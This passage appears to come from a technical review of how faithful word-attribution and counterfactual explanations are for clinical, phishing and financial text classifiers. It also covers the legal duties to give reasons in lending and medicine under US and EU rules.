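An overlap of 0.66 means that two runs on the same post typically share about eight of their ten top words. Trying three ways to remove a word is good practice, and the choice changed the score only modestly. However, the test lacks a random ranking for comparison. Reddit posts are often short, and masking any ten words of a 30-word post could change the classifier's output a lot, so a score of 0.25 might be impressive or ordinary.

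### Predicting death from notes

*Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith, 2025) describes a system that predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care data. One model received vital signs and another received the clinical notes. A logistic regression combined their outputs, so its formula shows exactly how far each source moved the final score. For a typical patient, the notes accounted for about 37 percent of the two sources' total effect on the score.

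Bakumenko and colleagues list the words in the notes with the largest integrated gradients, such as "opacification" for higher risk and "nsr" (normal sinus rhythm) for lower risk, but only as an illustration. They report no deletion test or other measure of faithfulness for these lists. The exact split between the two sources doesn't make the word scores more reliable.

In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) worried that a model predicting death within 30 days of discharge might depend on shortcuts such as templates, separators or the marks left by removing patients' names. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an encoder's internal representations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any token. A language model labelled each feature as a clinical concept or an artefact, and the researchers subtracted the artefacts during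 fine-tuning.

Mu and Chen scored each remaining feature by its activation times the gradient in its direction. They compared these quick estimates with the exact change in output when each feature was removed, and the rank correlation across 30 notes was 0.976. This is strong evidence that the estimates are a good substitute for removing features one by one, but it doesn't test the labels. If the language model labelled a feature "palliative care" when the feature responded to a section heading, the correlation would be just as high. Mu and Chen acknowledge that clinicians still need to validate the labels and assess the explanations.

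### Negation, copied text and other difficulties

**Negation.** A hypothetical classifier decides whether a clinic note suggests a heart attack. Given the note "Follow-up visit. No chest pain. Walks two miles daily", it predicts "no heart attack".

| Change to the note | Probability of "no heart attack" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | – |
| Delete "no" | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Replace "no" with a mask token | 0.60 | 0.35 |
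| Delete "no" and "chest" | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Delete "chest" | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Delete "chest" and "pain" | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Delete "no chest pain" | 0.88 | 0.07 |

The rationale "no" has a comprehensiveness of 0.75, while the whole phrase "no chest pain" has 0.07. A doctor would call the phrase the evidence and the single word meaningless. Both scores are accurate, but only the phrase's score measures the loss of evidence, because deleting the phrase leaves a note that doesn't mention chest pain, while deleting "no" leaves a note about a patient who has it.

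The order of deletion also matters: deleting "no", then "chest", then "pain" gives an average fall of 0.44, but deleting "chest", then "pain", then "no" gives 0.04. A method can therefore score highly on clinical text by ranking negations first. Testers could reduce the problem by deleting a negation together with everything it applies to. Bakumenko and colleagues do something similar for display, joining a negation to the next word to make "denies pain" or "no insulin". Applied literally, that rule would split this example into "no chest" and "pain", and in "denies fever, chills or chest pain" it would attach "denies" only to "fever".

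**Copied passages.** Doctors often copy yesterday's note into today's, so the same finding may appear many times. Deleting one copy barely changes the prediction, as with the redundant fraud cues. Bakumenko and colleagues merge frequent duplicates in the displayed list and keep only the highest score, which can understate a repeated word's contribution. If "intubated" appears five times with a score of 0.04 each, it contributes 0.20 in total, but the list would show 0.04 and rank it below a word that appears once with 0.10.

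The abbreviation "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate, and highlighting it doesn't show which meaning the model represented. Filters that drop common words can also remove "OR" when it means operating room. Bakumenko's team keeps a list of clinical abbreviations that the filter must not remove.

**Rare conditions.** In the cancer reports, sufficiency tended to rise and comprehensiveness to fall as a cancer site became more common. Metzner and colleagues think the more likely cause is the model's greater confidence on common classes, since the specialists had no reason to highlight rare cancers less carefully. The strict sufficiency filter kept 95 percent of the passages for breast cancer and 70 percent for pancreatic cancer, which had far fewer reports. There were exceptions, such as thyroid cancer, which was rarer still but had 92 percent of its passages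 kept. Even so, a rare disease can have poor scores when the average over all patients is good.

A mortality model may predict a low risk because the note doesn't mention a ventilator or palliative care. Deleting words can't reveal this, because the evidence is something missing from the note. A tester would have to insert sentences and see whether the predicted risk rises, and someone would have to choose which sentences to try. A classifier can also rely on the length of a document, which a heat map of its words can't show. After Şerbetci and colleagues removed every token, their classifier still had an F1 score of about 0.35, which they attribute to the length of the text. Longer applications may describe people with more problems.

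### Edits that change the explanation

Clinical wording varies, so it would be a problem if a trivial rewording produced a different explanation. In *DARE*, Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023) searched for the word replacements that changed the attribution scores most without changing the predicted labels. To get replacements that suited the context, they used a language model chosen for each dataset because it was good at predicting missing words in that dataset. The table gives the cosine similarity between the scores before and after the replacements, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation.

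| Text | Gradient | DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' drug reviews | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Cancer research abstracts | 0.67 | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| Hospital discharge summaries | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

On discharge summaries, the search could make integrated gradients explanations unrecognisable, while attention changed much less. Ju and colleagues showed that a classifier can reach the same label from different words, so the smaller change doesn't mean attention is more faithful. Some edits also alter the meaning of the text. In a review of an antidepressant, for example, the search replaced "happier" with "anything". Ivankay and colleagues say they assumed the explanation methods reflect the model's behaviour and tested only robustness.

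Training against such edits raised the similarity for integrated gradients from 0.06 to 0.65 on the research abstracts. A hospital would have to retrain its classifier to get this benefit. The team also reports no result for its strongest training method on discharge summaries, the longest texts.

### What happens when clinicians see explanations

The best experiments with clinicians mostly used X-rays or structured patient data, so they apply to word highlights only by analogy. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians saw some predictions from a reasonably accurate model and others from a deliberately biased one. Half also saw heat maps on the X-rays.

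| Help given to the clinician | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0 percent |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heat maps recovered 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The maps highlighted parts of the image with no bearing on the diagnosis, which should have warned clinicians about the model, but most apparently missed the warning. An explanation that accurately shows a model's fault is of little use if the reader doesn't recognise the fault.

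Explanations can also add to the harm done by wrong AI recommendations. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues had 220 clinicians choose antidepressants for invented patients. Wrong recommendations with a short, easily understood explanation made their choices significantly worse than when they worked alone. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation with 220 physicians reading chest X-rays. When the AI was right, physicians were 92.8 percent accurate if the explanation marked the relevant area of the image and 85.3 percent accurate if it showed comparison images from previous cases. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 percent, so neither kind of explanation protected physicians from its errors.

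Mental-health professionals may respond differently. Islam and colleagues cite a study by Oliveira and colleagues in which LIME explanations and misclassifications reduced the professionals' trust. Trust alone is a poor measure of success, because a drop in trust is good only if it is limited to wrong predictions.

### Explanation or validation

The case for giving clinicians explanations is that they are responsible for each patient, and a model's accuracy over thousands of patients doesn't show whether its prediction is right for a particular one. Mu and Chen argue that a clinician can't justify escalating life support or starting palliative care based on an opaque alert. Bakumenko and colleagues imagine a dashboard that gives a brief reason for each risk estimate, so that a doctor can see whether the vital signs or the notes triggered the alarm and check them.

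Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, reply that current methods don't give the doctor that information either. A heat map shows which parts of the input were important, but people have to guess what about them mattered, and they tend to guess that the model used whatever they would have used themselves. The explanation is also an approximation that can be wrong, usually without any sign. In a clinical note, a highlight on "chest pain" doesn't show whether the classifier's output reflected pain that was present or pain that the patient denied.

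They would rather have thorough validation, including tests at other hospitals. Medicine already accepts treatments this way, since trials can show that a drug works before anyone fully understands how. They still see a use for explanations in development and auditing, where someone can look for patterns across many cases. For example, validation at another hospital would show that the pneumonia classifier with the form header fails there, and explanations could help engineers find out why.

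Later replies have mostly debated when explanations are needed. McCoy, Brenna and colleagues (2022), in *Believing in black boxes*, agree that evidence-based medicine doesn't require explainable models. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, examined a system that detects cardiac arrest during emergency calls and concluded that an explanation's value depends on the setting, the user, the system's role in the decision and how well the explanation itself has been validated.

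In the experiments with clinicians, explanations did little to help people catch wrong predictions, which supports Ghassemi and her co-authors on the point that matters most for safety. Their objection is weaker when the highlighted passage is enough to check the prediction. If "type 2 diabetes" is highlighted, a coder can confirm the code from the note, even if the classifier relied on something else. Highlighting "opacification" shows a doctor that the patient's lungs look abnormal, but the doctor still has to decide whether a 40 percent risk of death is right.

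## Fraud detection and financial text

Most fraud and credit models use tables of numbers and categories, such as a payment's amount, time and merchant, and most published work on explaining financial models concerns this kind of data. The results transfer poorly to text because messages don't have fixed columns as payment records do. The words differ from one message to the next, and removing a word can make a sentence odd or reverse its meaning.

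Text classifiers in finance also flag phishing emails and scam texts, rate company news as good or bad, classify central bank statements, judge whether a merger rumour will lead to a deal, sort customer complaints and label confidential documents. There is less evidence than in medicine on whether their explanations are faithful. Researchers have run a deletion test on financial headlines, but for scam messages they have mostly just displayed the word scores.

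### Financial news and bank documents

FinBERT, a BERT model adapted to financial language, gives each text a probability of being positive, neutral or negative. In *Fine-Tuning and Explaining FinBERT for Sector-Specific Financial News*, Cristescu, Brândaș and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it on part of a set of 1,500 hand-labelled headlines. The fine-tuned model classified 71.6 percent of the held-out headlines correctly. They then removed tokens in the order each of three methods ranked them.

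| Method | AOPC |
|---|---|
| LIME | 0.365 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.222 |
| Attention rollout | 0.116 |

The differences were statistically significant. But the comparison did not include a random ranking, so rollout's 0.116 may be no better than chance on texts as short as headlines. LIME also has an advantage in this test because it computes its scores by removing words.

Cristescu and colleagues also compared a model trained on human labels with one trained on labels from VADER, a word-list tool. The two models' SHAP word rankings had a correlation of only 0.11, and the researchers concluded that noisy labels produce misleading explanations. But the models may rely on different words, so the low correlation is better evidence that a model was badly trained than that its explanation was bad.

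Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, calculated exact Shapley values for FinBERT by choosing two or three phrases, giving each a neutral replacement, and running the model on every combination. In a sentence about strong quarterly earnings, "strong" scored 0.95 and "earnings" 0.05. When they changed "strong" to "stable", "stable" scored 0.57 and "earnings" 0.34, because "stable" is clearly good news only if the reader knows what is stable.

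Chen and Guo prove that these values follow several rules. For example, a phrase that never lowers the output, whatever the other phrases are, can't get a negative score. These rules bear on faithfulness because they concern the model's behaviour. Chen and Guo also cite agreement with financial knowledge as support, but that is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. In a sentence about Tesla, "gross margin" scores higher than "earnings", which they attribute to the company's stage of growth, but FinBERT may have produced the difference for some other reason.

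In the most useful example, a general-purpose classifier wrongly assigned a description of the hedge fund Voleon to the technology sector, with a probability of 64 percent, compared with 14 percent for finance. The phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning" contributed 0.50 to the technology score, while "trading strategies" added only 0.06 to the finance score. A developer could conclude that the model needs training on more financial text.

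Other studies use attribution scores without testing them this way. *Sentiment Analysis in Finance* (2023) compiled a list of positive and negative financial words from a transformer's SHAP scores. *FinLLM-KG* (2026) shows how four facts from a company's annual report moved a language model's rating of one article from −0.866 to 0.790. The facts' scores add up to the full change of 1.656, as Shapley values always do.

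For *Explainable AI for Automatic Document Classification in Regulated Finance*, Stenhammar and Alavala (2026) worked with Norion Bank on a BERT model that sorts documents into four levels, from public to strictly confidential. They generated the training documents from templates to avoid using real secrets. The model labelled all 320 validation documents correctly but only three of six documents that the bank supplied separately, so it had probably learned the wording of the templates.

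Attention and integrated gradients agreed on few of the model's most important words. Their average overlap was 0.108, about what two five-word lists would have if they shared one word. Stenhammar and Alavala treat agreement as a sign of reliability, but Neely and colleagues' results are good reason to doubt that. A more direct check would be to delete "public" and "published" from a public document and see whether the label changes.

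### Scam and phishing messages

*A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (Sajad, 2025) explains a DistilBERT classifier's output for one phishing email and two altered versions of it. The email warned of "unauthorized actions linked to your account". Each altered version left out one word and misspelled several others. The table shows the top token for each method.

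| Version | Phishing probability | LIME | SHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99 | "your" (0.05) | "your" (0.03) | "your" (0.14) |
| Without "security" | 0.96 | "your" (0.41) | "your" (0.04) | "to" (0.54) |
| Without "unauthorized" | 0.98 | "your" (0.49) | "your" (0.07) | "to" (1.20) |

LIME's score for "your" rose eightfold in the first altered version, although the prediction hardly changed, possibly because the original email contained redundant evidence. The integrated gradients scores changed more, and the score for one "your" became negative. Sajad compared the lists by eye and left formal measures of stability to later work. Since each version combines a deletion with several misspellings, the comparison can't show the effect of any one word.

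Sajad trained a second model to withstand misspellings. With 20 percent of characters corrupted, it was 93.2 percent accurate, compared with 54.5 percent for the ordinary model. The word "your" ranked first in all nine of the second model's explanations. The classifier may well depend on this word, even if an analyst finds it too common to be convincing.

In the last step, a small language model turns LIME's top ten words into a sentence or two for the user. It is instructed to relate the words to common phishing tactics, such as urgency or impersonation, so it could name a tactic that had no part in the classification, even if LIME's words were right. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) carries a similar risk because a DistilBERT model classifies the email, while separate keyword rules produce the intent labels and urgency score. Those outputs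 may help an analyst, but they don't explain the model's decision.

Several other studies report word scores for phishing classifiers. Uddin, Mahiuddin and Sarker (2026), in *An explainable transformer-based model for phishing email detection*, use LIME and two other tools to score words for a RoBERTa model. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses SHAP plots of individual errors to argue that its best model relies on a simple and brittle rule. Such plots can suggest what went wrong, but testing that explanation still requires changing the highlighted words and rerunning the model. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (2026) rightly treats LIME, SHAP and attention as supporting evidence, not as proof of what caused a prediction.

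In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal (2025) measured a different property, the similarity between the SHAP values for a generative model's prediction and those for its written explanation. On 20 phishing emails, a Llama model scored 0.97 out of 1 but caught 40 percent, while a Wizard model scored 0.12 and caught 80 percent. A high score means that the prediction and the explanation depend on the same words, but both can still be wrong.

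### Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual explanation is an edited version of the text that gets a different label, ideally with the smallest possible change. Yang, Kenny and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Transformers in Financial Text Classification*, introduced a method for news about mergers. Their classifier predicted whether a report would lead to a completed deal or remain a rumour, using 4,098 items. The method has four steps:

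1. Score each word by how much the model's output changes without it. In a phrase such as "not closing", remove both words together.
2. Mask the highest-scoring word and have a language model suggest words that fit the gap.
3. Keep only suggestions that usually push the classifier towards the other label.
4. If the label still doesn't change, continue with the next word.

Two variants delete or insert words instead, which makes it easier to find an edit that works but often produces worse sentences. "Announced" was the strongest sign of a completed deal, and "talks" of a rumour. "Could" was among the top 15 words for both outcomes, so its effect evidently depends on context.

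Part of a counterfactual's faithfulness is easy to check by running the classifier on the edited text. If the label changes, the explanation is right about that edit. It is harder to show that no smaller edit would work, because the number of possible edits grows quickly with the length of the text. A label change also doesn't prove that the original word was the reason for the original label. Replacing "announced" with "considering" removes evidence for a deal and adds evidence for a rumour, and the new word alone may have changed the label.

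The earlier message "Account suspended, please verify immediately" shows how counterfactuals differ from word scores. The fraud score rises by 0.6 if the message contains "suspended", "verify" or both, and by another 0.3 if it contains "immediately", so the full message scores 0.9. Suppose the bank flags any message that scores above 0.5. Deleting any one of these words leaves the score at 0.6 or more. Deleting "suspended" and "verify" lowers it to 0.3, and this is the only pair whose deletion clears the message. Yet occlusion gives both words a score of 0 and ranks "immediately" first. The counterfactual shows which deletions would change the decision, but not how much each word contributed to the score.

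*Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification* (Dobiczek, 2024) tested three types of counterfactual generator on sentences from the US Federal Reserve's policy communications. Fluent English speakers judged whether the edited sentences were well written, and central bank employees judged whether they were realistic. Both groups preferred minimal edits. The central bank employees found sentences with misused technical terms less believable than sentences with none. Most of the automatic metrics did not correlate with either group's judgements. These judgements concern plausibility, and an edit that changes the label is still accurate about the classifier even if it reads awkwardly.

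### When the average hides the fraud

Fraud is rare, so a faithfulness score averaged over all messages mostly measures the faithfulness of explanations for legitimate ones. Suppose a bank tests an explanation method on 10,000 messages, of which 50 are fraudulent, and the classifier labels all 10,000 correctly. The comprehensiveness scores in this example are invented.

| Messages | Number | Explanation method | Random ranking |
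|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 9,950 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Fraudulent | 50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.399 | 0.10 |

The method seems to be about four times as good as chance on average, but it is no better than chance on the messages that analysts have to investigate. If its score on fraud rose to 0.40, the overall average would rise by only 0.0015.

The average can also make a good method look bad. An ordinary message may contain no single word that makes it legitimate, so deleting words barely changes the classifier's output. If a method scored 0.02 on legitimate messages and 0.60 on fraud, its average would be 0.023.

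Banks should therefore report the fraud class separately, with its own random baseline and enough fraud cases. If scores vary between messages with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 50 cases has a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.08. Reducing the margin to 0.02 takes about 865 cases, and at this rate of fraud, a random sample would need about 173,000 messages to include that many. Collecting known fraud cases for the test takes much less work.

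Classifiers make mistakes, so explanations of correct alerts, false alarms and missed fraud need separate scores too. An explanation should show why the model flagged the message in a false alarm, or why it failed to flag the message in a missed fraud. Research datasets offer little chance to study this problem because they contain so much fraud. Phishing made up 39 percent of the emails in Sajad's dataset and half of those in Kuikel and colleagues' test.

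Models applied to financial news can do very badly on the rarer class. Karaoglu and Gowda (2026), in *Can News Predict the Market?*, used several models to predict whether share prices would rise, fall or stay about the same. FinBERT classified 97 percent of sentences correctly on a clean sentiment benchmark, but correctly predicted only one of 38 price falls. A faithfulness score for those correct predictions would depend on a single case.

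Karaoglu and Gowda used LIME to highlight words. They tested their main model's predictions by removing whole articles, most influential first, until the label changed. The median prediction changed after ten articles were removed, and about one in ten changed after a single article was removed. This identifies fragile predictions, but it doesn't test whether LIME chose the right words.

### What fraud analysts need

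Fraudsters change their wording to get past filters. In *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, a DistilBERT model's accuracy fell from 99 percent on ordinary emails to 64 percent on 275 adversarial ones. An earlier version of the classifier in *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* did well on familiar data but failed on real phishing emails it had not seen. The results of a faithfulness test on last year's scams may therefore not hold for this year's, so a bank should repeat the test on recent cases. The test should remove whole words, because a tokenizer may split a disguised word such as "acc0unt" into several pieces.

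An analyst may have only a few minutes per alert, which limits how much of an explanation they can read. A method that ranks half the words in an email well is of little use if its top five are poor. A better test would limit the explanation to, say, five words, check whether those words alone still trigger the alert, and rerun the method to see whether it picks the same words.

Banks would also have to test whether explanations improve analysts' decisions, including on false alarms. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a review, describes a system whose explanations helped users of different ages recognise scam texts. This is good evidence that the explanations are useful to the public, but analysts do a different job.

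Detailed reasons can also help fraudsters. Denis and Meurant (2025), in *Robustness analysis of a multi-component phishing detection model*, used explanations to guide handmade attacks on a phishing detector. A counterfactual is especially risky because it is an example of a message that gets through. In the three-cue message, it would show the sender which two words to drop.

A bank can show the full explanation to its analysts and give outsiders only a general reason, although lenders have less freedom to do this when they refuse credit. Withholding the explanation offers limited protection, since occlusion and LIME need only the model's outputs. A fraudster who can send many test messages and see which ones arrive can find an edit that gets past the filter without any explanation. Limiting this kind of testing therefore matters as much as limiting what the bank discloses.

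## Legal duties to give reasons in lending and medicine

A US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant why, and EU law gives people a similar right when a computer makes an important decision about them. Medical software and bank models mostly come under rules about safety and risk. The table shows whether each set of rules requires an explanation to be accurate about the model and understandable to a person, and whether it names a test. Understandable is different from plausible, because an applicant can understand a reason and still find it absurd.

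| Rules | Accurate about the model | Understandable to a person | Test of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit refusals (Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Regulation B) | Required | Reasons must be specific but can be very brief | None, but two accepted ways to select reasons |
| EU automated decisions (General Data Protection Regulation) | Required | Required | None |
| EU high-risk AI (AI Act, Article 86) | Implied | Required | None |
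| US clinical software (Food and Drug Administration guidance) | Implied | Recommended | Usability tests in some cases |
| EU medical devices (Medical Device Regulation) | No rule for single outputs | Instructions for use only | None |
| US bank models (2026 supervisory guidance) | Not required | Not required | None, but "interpretability measures" are an option |

### Refusing credit in the United States

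The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and Congress amended it in 1976 to require adverse action notices. A lender that refuses credit or worsens the terms of existing credit must state its principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. Shanklin and colleagues write that, according to the legislative history, the notices were meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves, and to help applicants learn where they fell short or spot errors in their records. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, legislators thought it would help people to know, for example, that the reason was a recent change of job.

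Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires specific reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score", according to the text quoted in *Reg B Adverse Action*. It also can't just tick the closest reason on a standard form. For example, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references", according to the copy of the regulation's appendix on CustomsMobile.

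Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of these rules, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can cite only factors that the scoring system used, and can't leave out a principal reason even if it looks odd to the applicant, such as the age of a car. The interpretation puts faithfulness above plausibility. If a lender's model depended on a form number, as the invented pneumonia classifier did, the notice would have to mention it.

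The interpretation requires much less detail. A notice can say "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The interpretation doesn't require a specific number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

For scoring systems, the interpretation describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, either for applicants at or just above the pass mark or for all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average. The table applies both methods to an invented applicant, with each shortfall in brackets.

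| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, narrowly approved | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 10 | 25 (15) | 22 (12) |
| Payment history | 30 | 40 (10) | 50 (20) |
| Debt relative to income | 20 | 32 (12) | 30 (10) |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method names residence and debt, while the second names payment history and residence. Both notices are acceptable, so the law requires accurate reasons but allows more than one accurate list.

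Other methods are acceptable if their results are "substantially similar" to those of either method. This could serve as a rough test, but it's hard to apply to a neural network because the network may produce only one score for the whole application, rather than separate points for each factor as a traditional scorecard does.

In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular stating that the duty to give accurate reasons applies fully to complex algorithms, and in 2023 it issued a second circular on these notices. It withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The National Law Review's *CFPB Withdraws Dozens of Guidance Documents as Part of Deregulatory Push* (2025) reports that the bureau withdrew nearly 70 documents that day, citing compliance burdens and overlap with other agencies, among other reasons. The withdrawal didn't change the Act, Regulation B or the official interpretation.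 A 2026 rule removed Regulation B's "effects test", which concerned lending practices with discriminatory results, but Shanklin and colleagues note that it left the notice requirements in place.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select reasons when the credit model is a complex one, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Shanklin and colleagues use this procedure as their case study. It works on tabular data, such as the number of missed payments, and has four steps:

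1. Group related columns into factors that an applicant would understand. Several measures of past borrowing might become "credit history".
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's score and the reference's among the factors.
4. Name the k factors with the largest shares.

The score is the log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability that the applicant won't repay. A higher score is worse for the applicant.

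This procedure selects reasons and doesn't test them, but Shanklin and colleagues show that it implies a particular measure of faithfulness. If N is a notice that names k factors, and D is a set of factors reset to the reference's values, its score is:

faithfulness of N = correlation between [s(x) − s(x with D reset)] and [number of factors in both N and D] / k

The procedure draws the sets D with the same weights as KernelSHAP. A notice scores well if the applicant's risk score tends to fall further when more of the named factors are reset. This measure always ranks notices of the same length in the same order as the average Shapley value of their named factors. Anyone who uses the procedure therefore accepts this measure, and can ask whether it suits an adverse action notice.

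The law gives some guidance on choosing the reference profile. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval limit. This also matches the first method in the official interpretation and shows applicants what they would have needed to qualify. The Wells Fargo researchers allow such a reference, but their illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every column.

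The choice of reference could change the main reason given for a refusal. Suppose an applicant has a credit history of six years, narrowly approved applicants average five, and the favourable profile has fifteen. Compared with the favourable profile, a short credit history might be the main reason for refusal, even though the applicant's history is longer than that of many people who were approved. A reference near the approval limit is well supported, but it is not compulsory, because the second accepted method compares the applicant with everyone who applied.

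The law doesn't settle how to treat factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is reset |
|---|---|---|
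| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and enquiries. Its correlation score is 0.69, compared with 0.43 for a notice that names the two interacting factors. But resetting either interacting factor would help the applicant more than resetting missed payments or enquiries. If the log-odds were 3.5 above the lender's limit, correcting an error in the record of credit use would be enough for approval, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that record.

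The Shapley ranking avoids counting the joint effect of 4 twice, but an argument against it is that a notice should help people find errors and improve their applications. Neither argument is decisive, because ranking by individual effects would give two factors zero if either alone were enough to trigger a penalty, as occlusion does with the redundant fraud cues. The official interpretation requires the actual principal reasons but doesn't define how to rank reasons that interact.

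A lender could at least calculate both columns. With ten factors, calculating their individual effects takes only ten extra runs of the model. If a factor missing from the notice would reverse the decision by itself, someone should review the notice before it goes out.

### If the lender's model used text

The legal duty would be the same for a text classifier, but the procedure would need several changes. Suppose an applicant writes, "I missed two payments in March while I was on maternity leave. I have since moved to a permanent job."

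Unlike a table, a letter has no columns to group into factors, so the lender would have to decide which passages belong to "payment history" and which to "employment", and the first sentence concerns both. The lender would still have to decide this if it scored single tokens and added up the scores, because a notice that gives "March" as a reason would be useless to the applicant.

The reference is also harder to define for text. In a table, the lender can replace two missed payments with zero. Letters from approved applicants can't be averaged, and deleting "missed" leaves "I two payments in March", which is unlike anything in the training data. A neutral replacement such as "I made my payments in March" reads naturally and is similar to the phrases Chen and Guo used with FinBERT. But someone has to write it, and different wording could change the score.

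The third problem arises when the lender turns highlighted words into a stated reason. If the model depended on "maternity", a notice that cites "employment" would be plausible and specific enough to pass unnoticed, but it would conceal possible sex discrimination, which these notices are supposed to discourage. Testing the highlighted words alone wouldn't reveal this, because the error occurs after the words are highlighted. A better test would replace "maternity leave" with other kinds of leave, keep the employment facts the same, and check whether the score changes.

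Some lenders assess applicants in more than one stage. When an applicant fails at one stage, the CFPB requires the lender's reasons to come from that stage, even if another stage considered the same factors. So if a refusal came from a scoring stage that used a text classifier, reasons taken from the applicant's credit record would not meet this requirement.

### Automated decisions in the European Union

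The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to make the final decision (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*).

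In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, the company that made the assessment, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found that this didn't explain how the company had arrived at her score.

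When she tried to enforce that decision, another Austrian court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum the company should disclose. The list included the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated with the same rule from six months before hers to six months after, so that she could check that the information was accurate.

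The CJEU decided that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The words "actually applied" mean the explanation must be accurate. It must also let the person understand and challenge the decision, and a complex formula isn't enough, according to the court's press release, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

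That suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation, but it isn't a general test of faithfulness, and the court didn't name one. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company that regards the information as a trade secret must give it to an authority or court, which weighs the interests of both sides.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, if the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, it can apply when a human makes the final decision with the system's help. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already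 provide the right.

The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A person refused a loan because of a credit model could therefore use Article 86, while a customer whose message set off a fraud classifier generally could not. The GDPR might still help that customer if the bank blocked the account automatically.

These duties are not yet fully in force. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so the postponement probably delays its practical effect too.

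### Software that advises clinicians

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosis and treatment as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that advises health professionals if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a professional's decision. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that fails a condition is still legal but is regulated as a device.

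The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation, which is not binding. For the condition on independent review, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the software, what data were used, and how well the software performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the output give relevant information about the individual patient, including anything missing or unexpected in the input. The FDA thinks it helps if clinicians can see how the software applied its logic to that patient.

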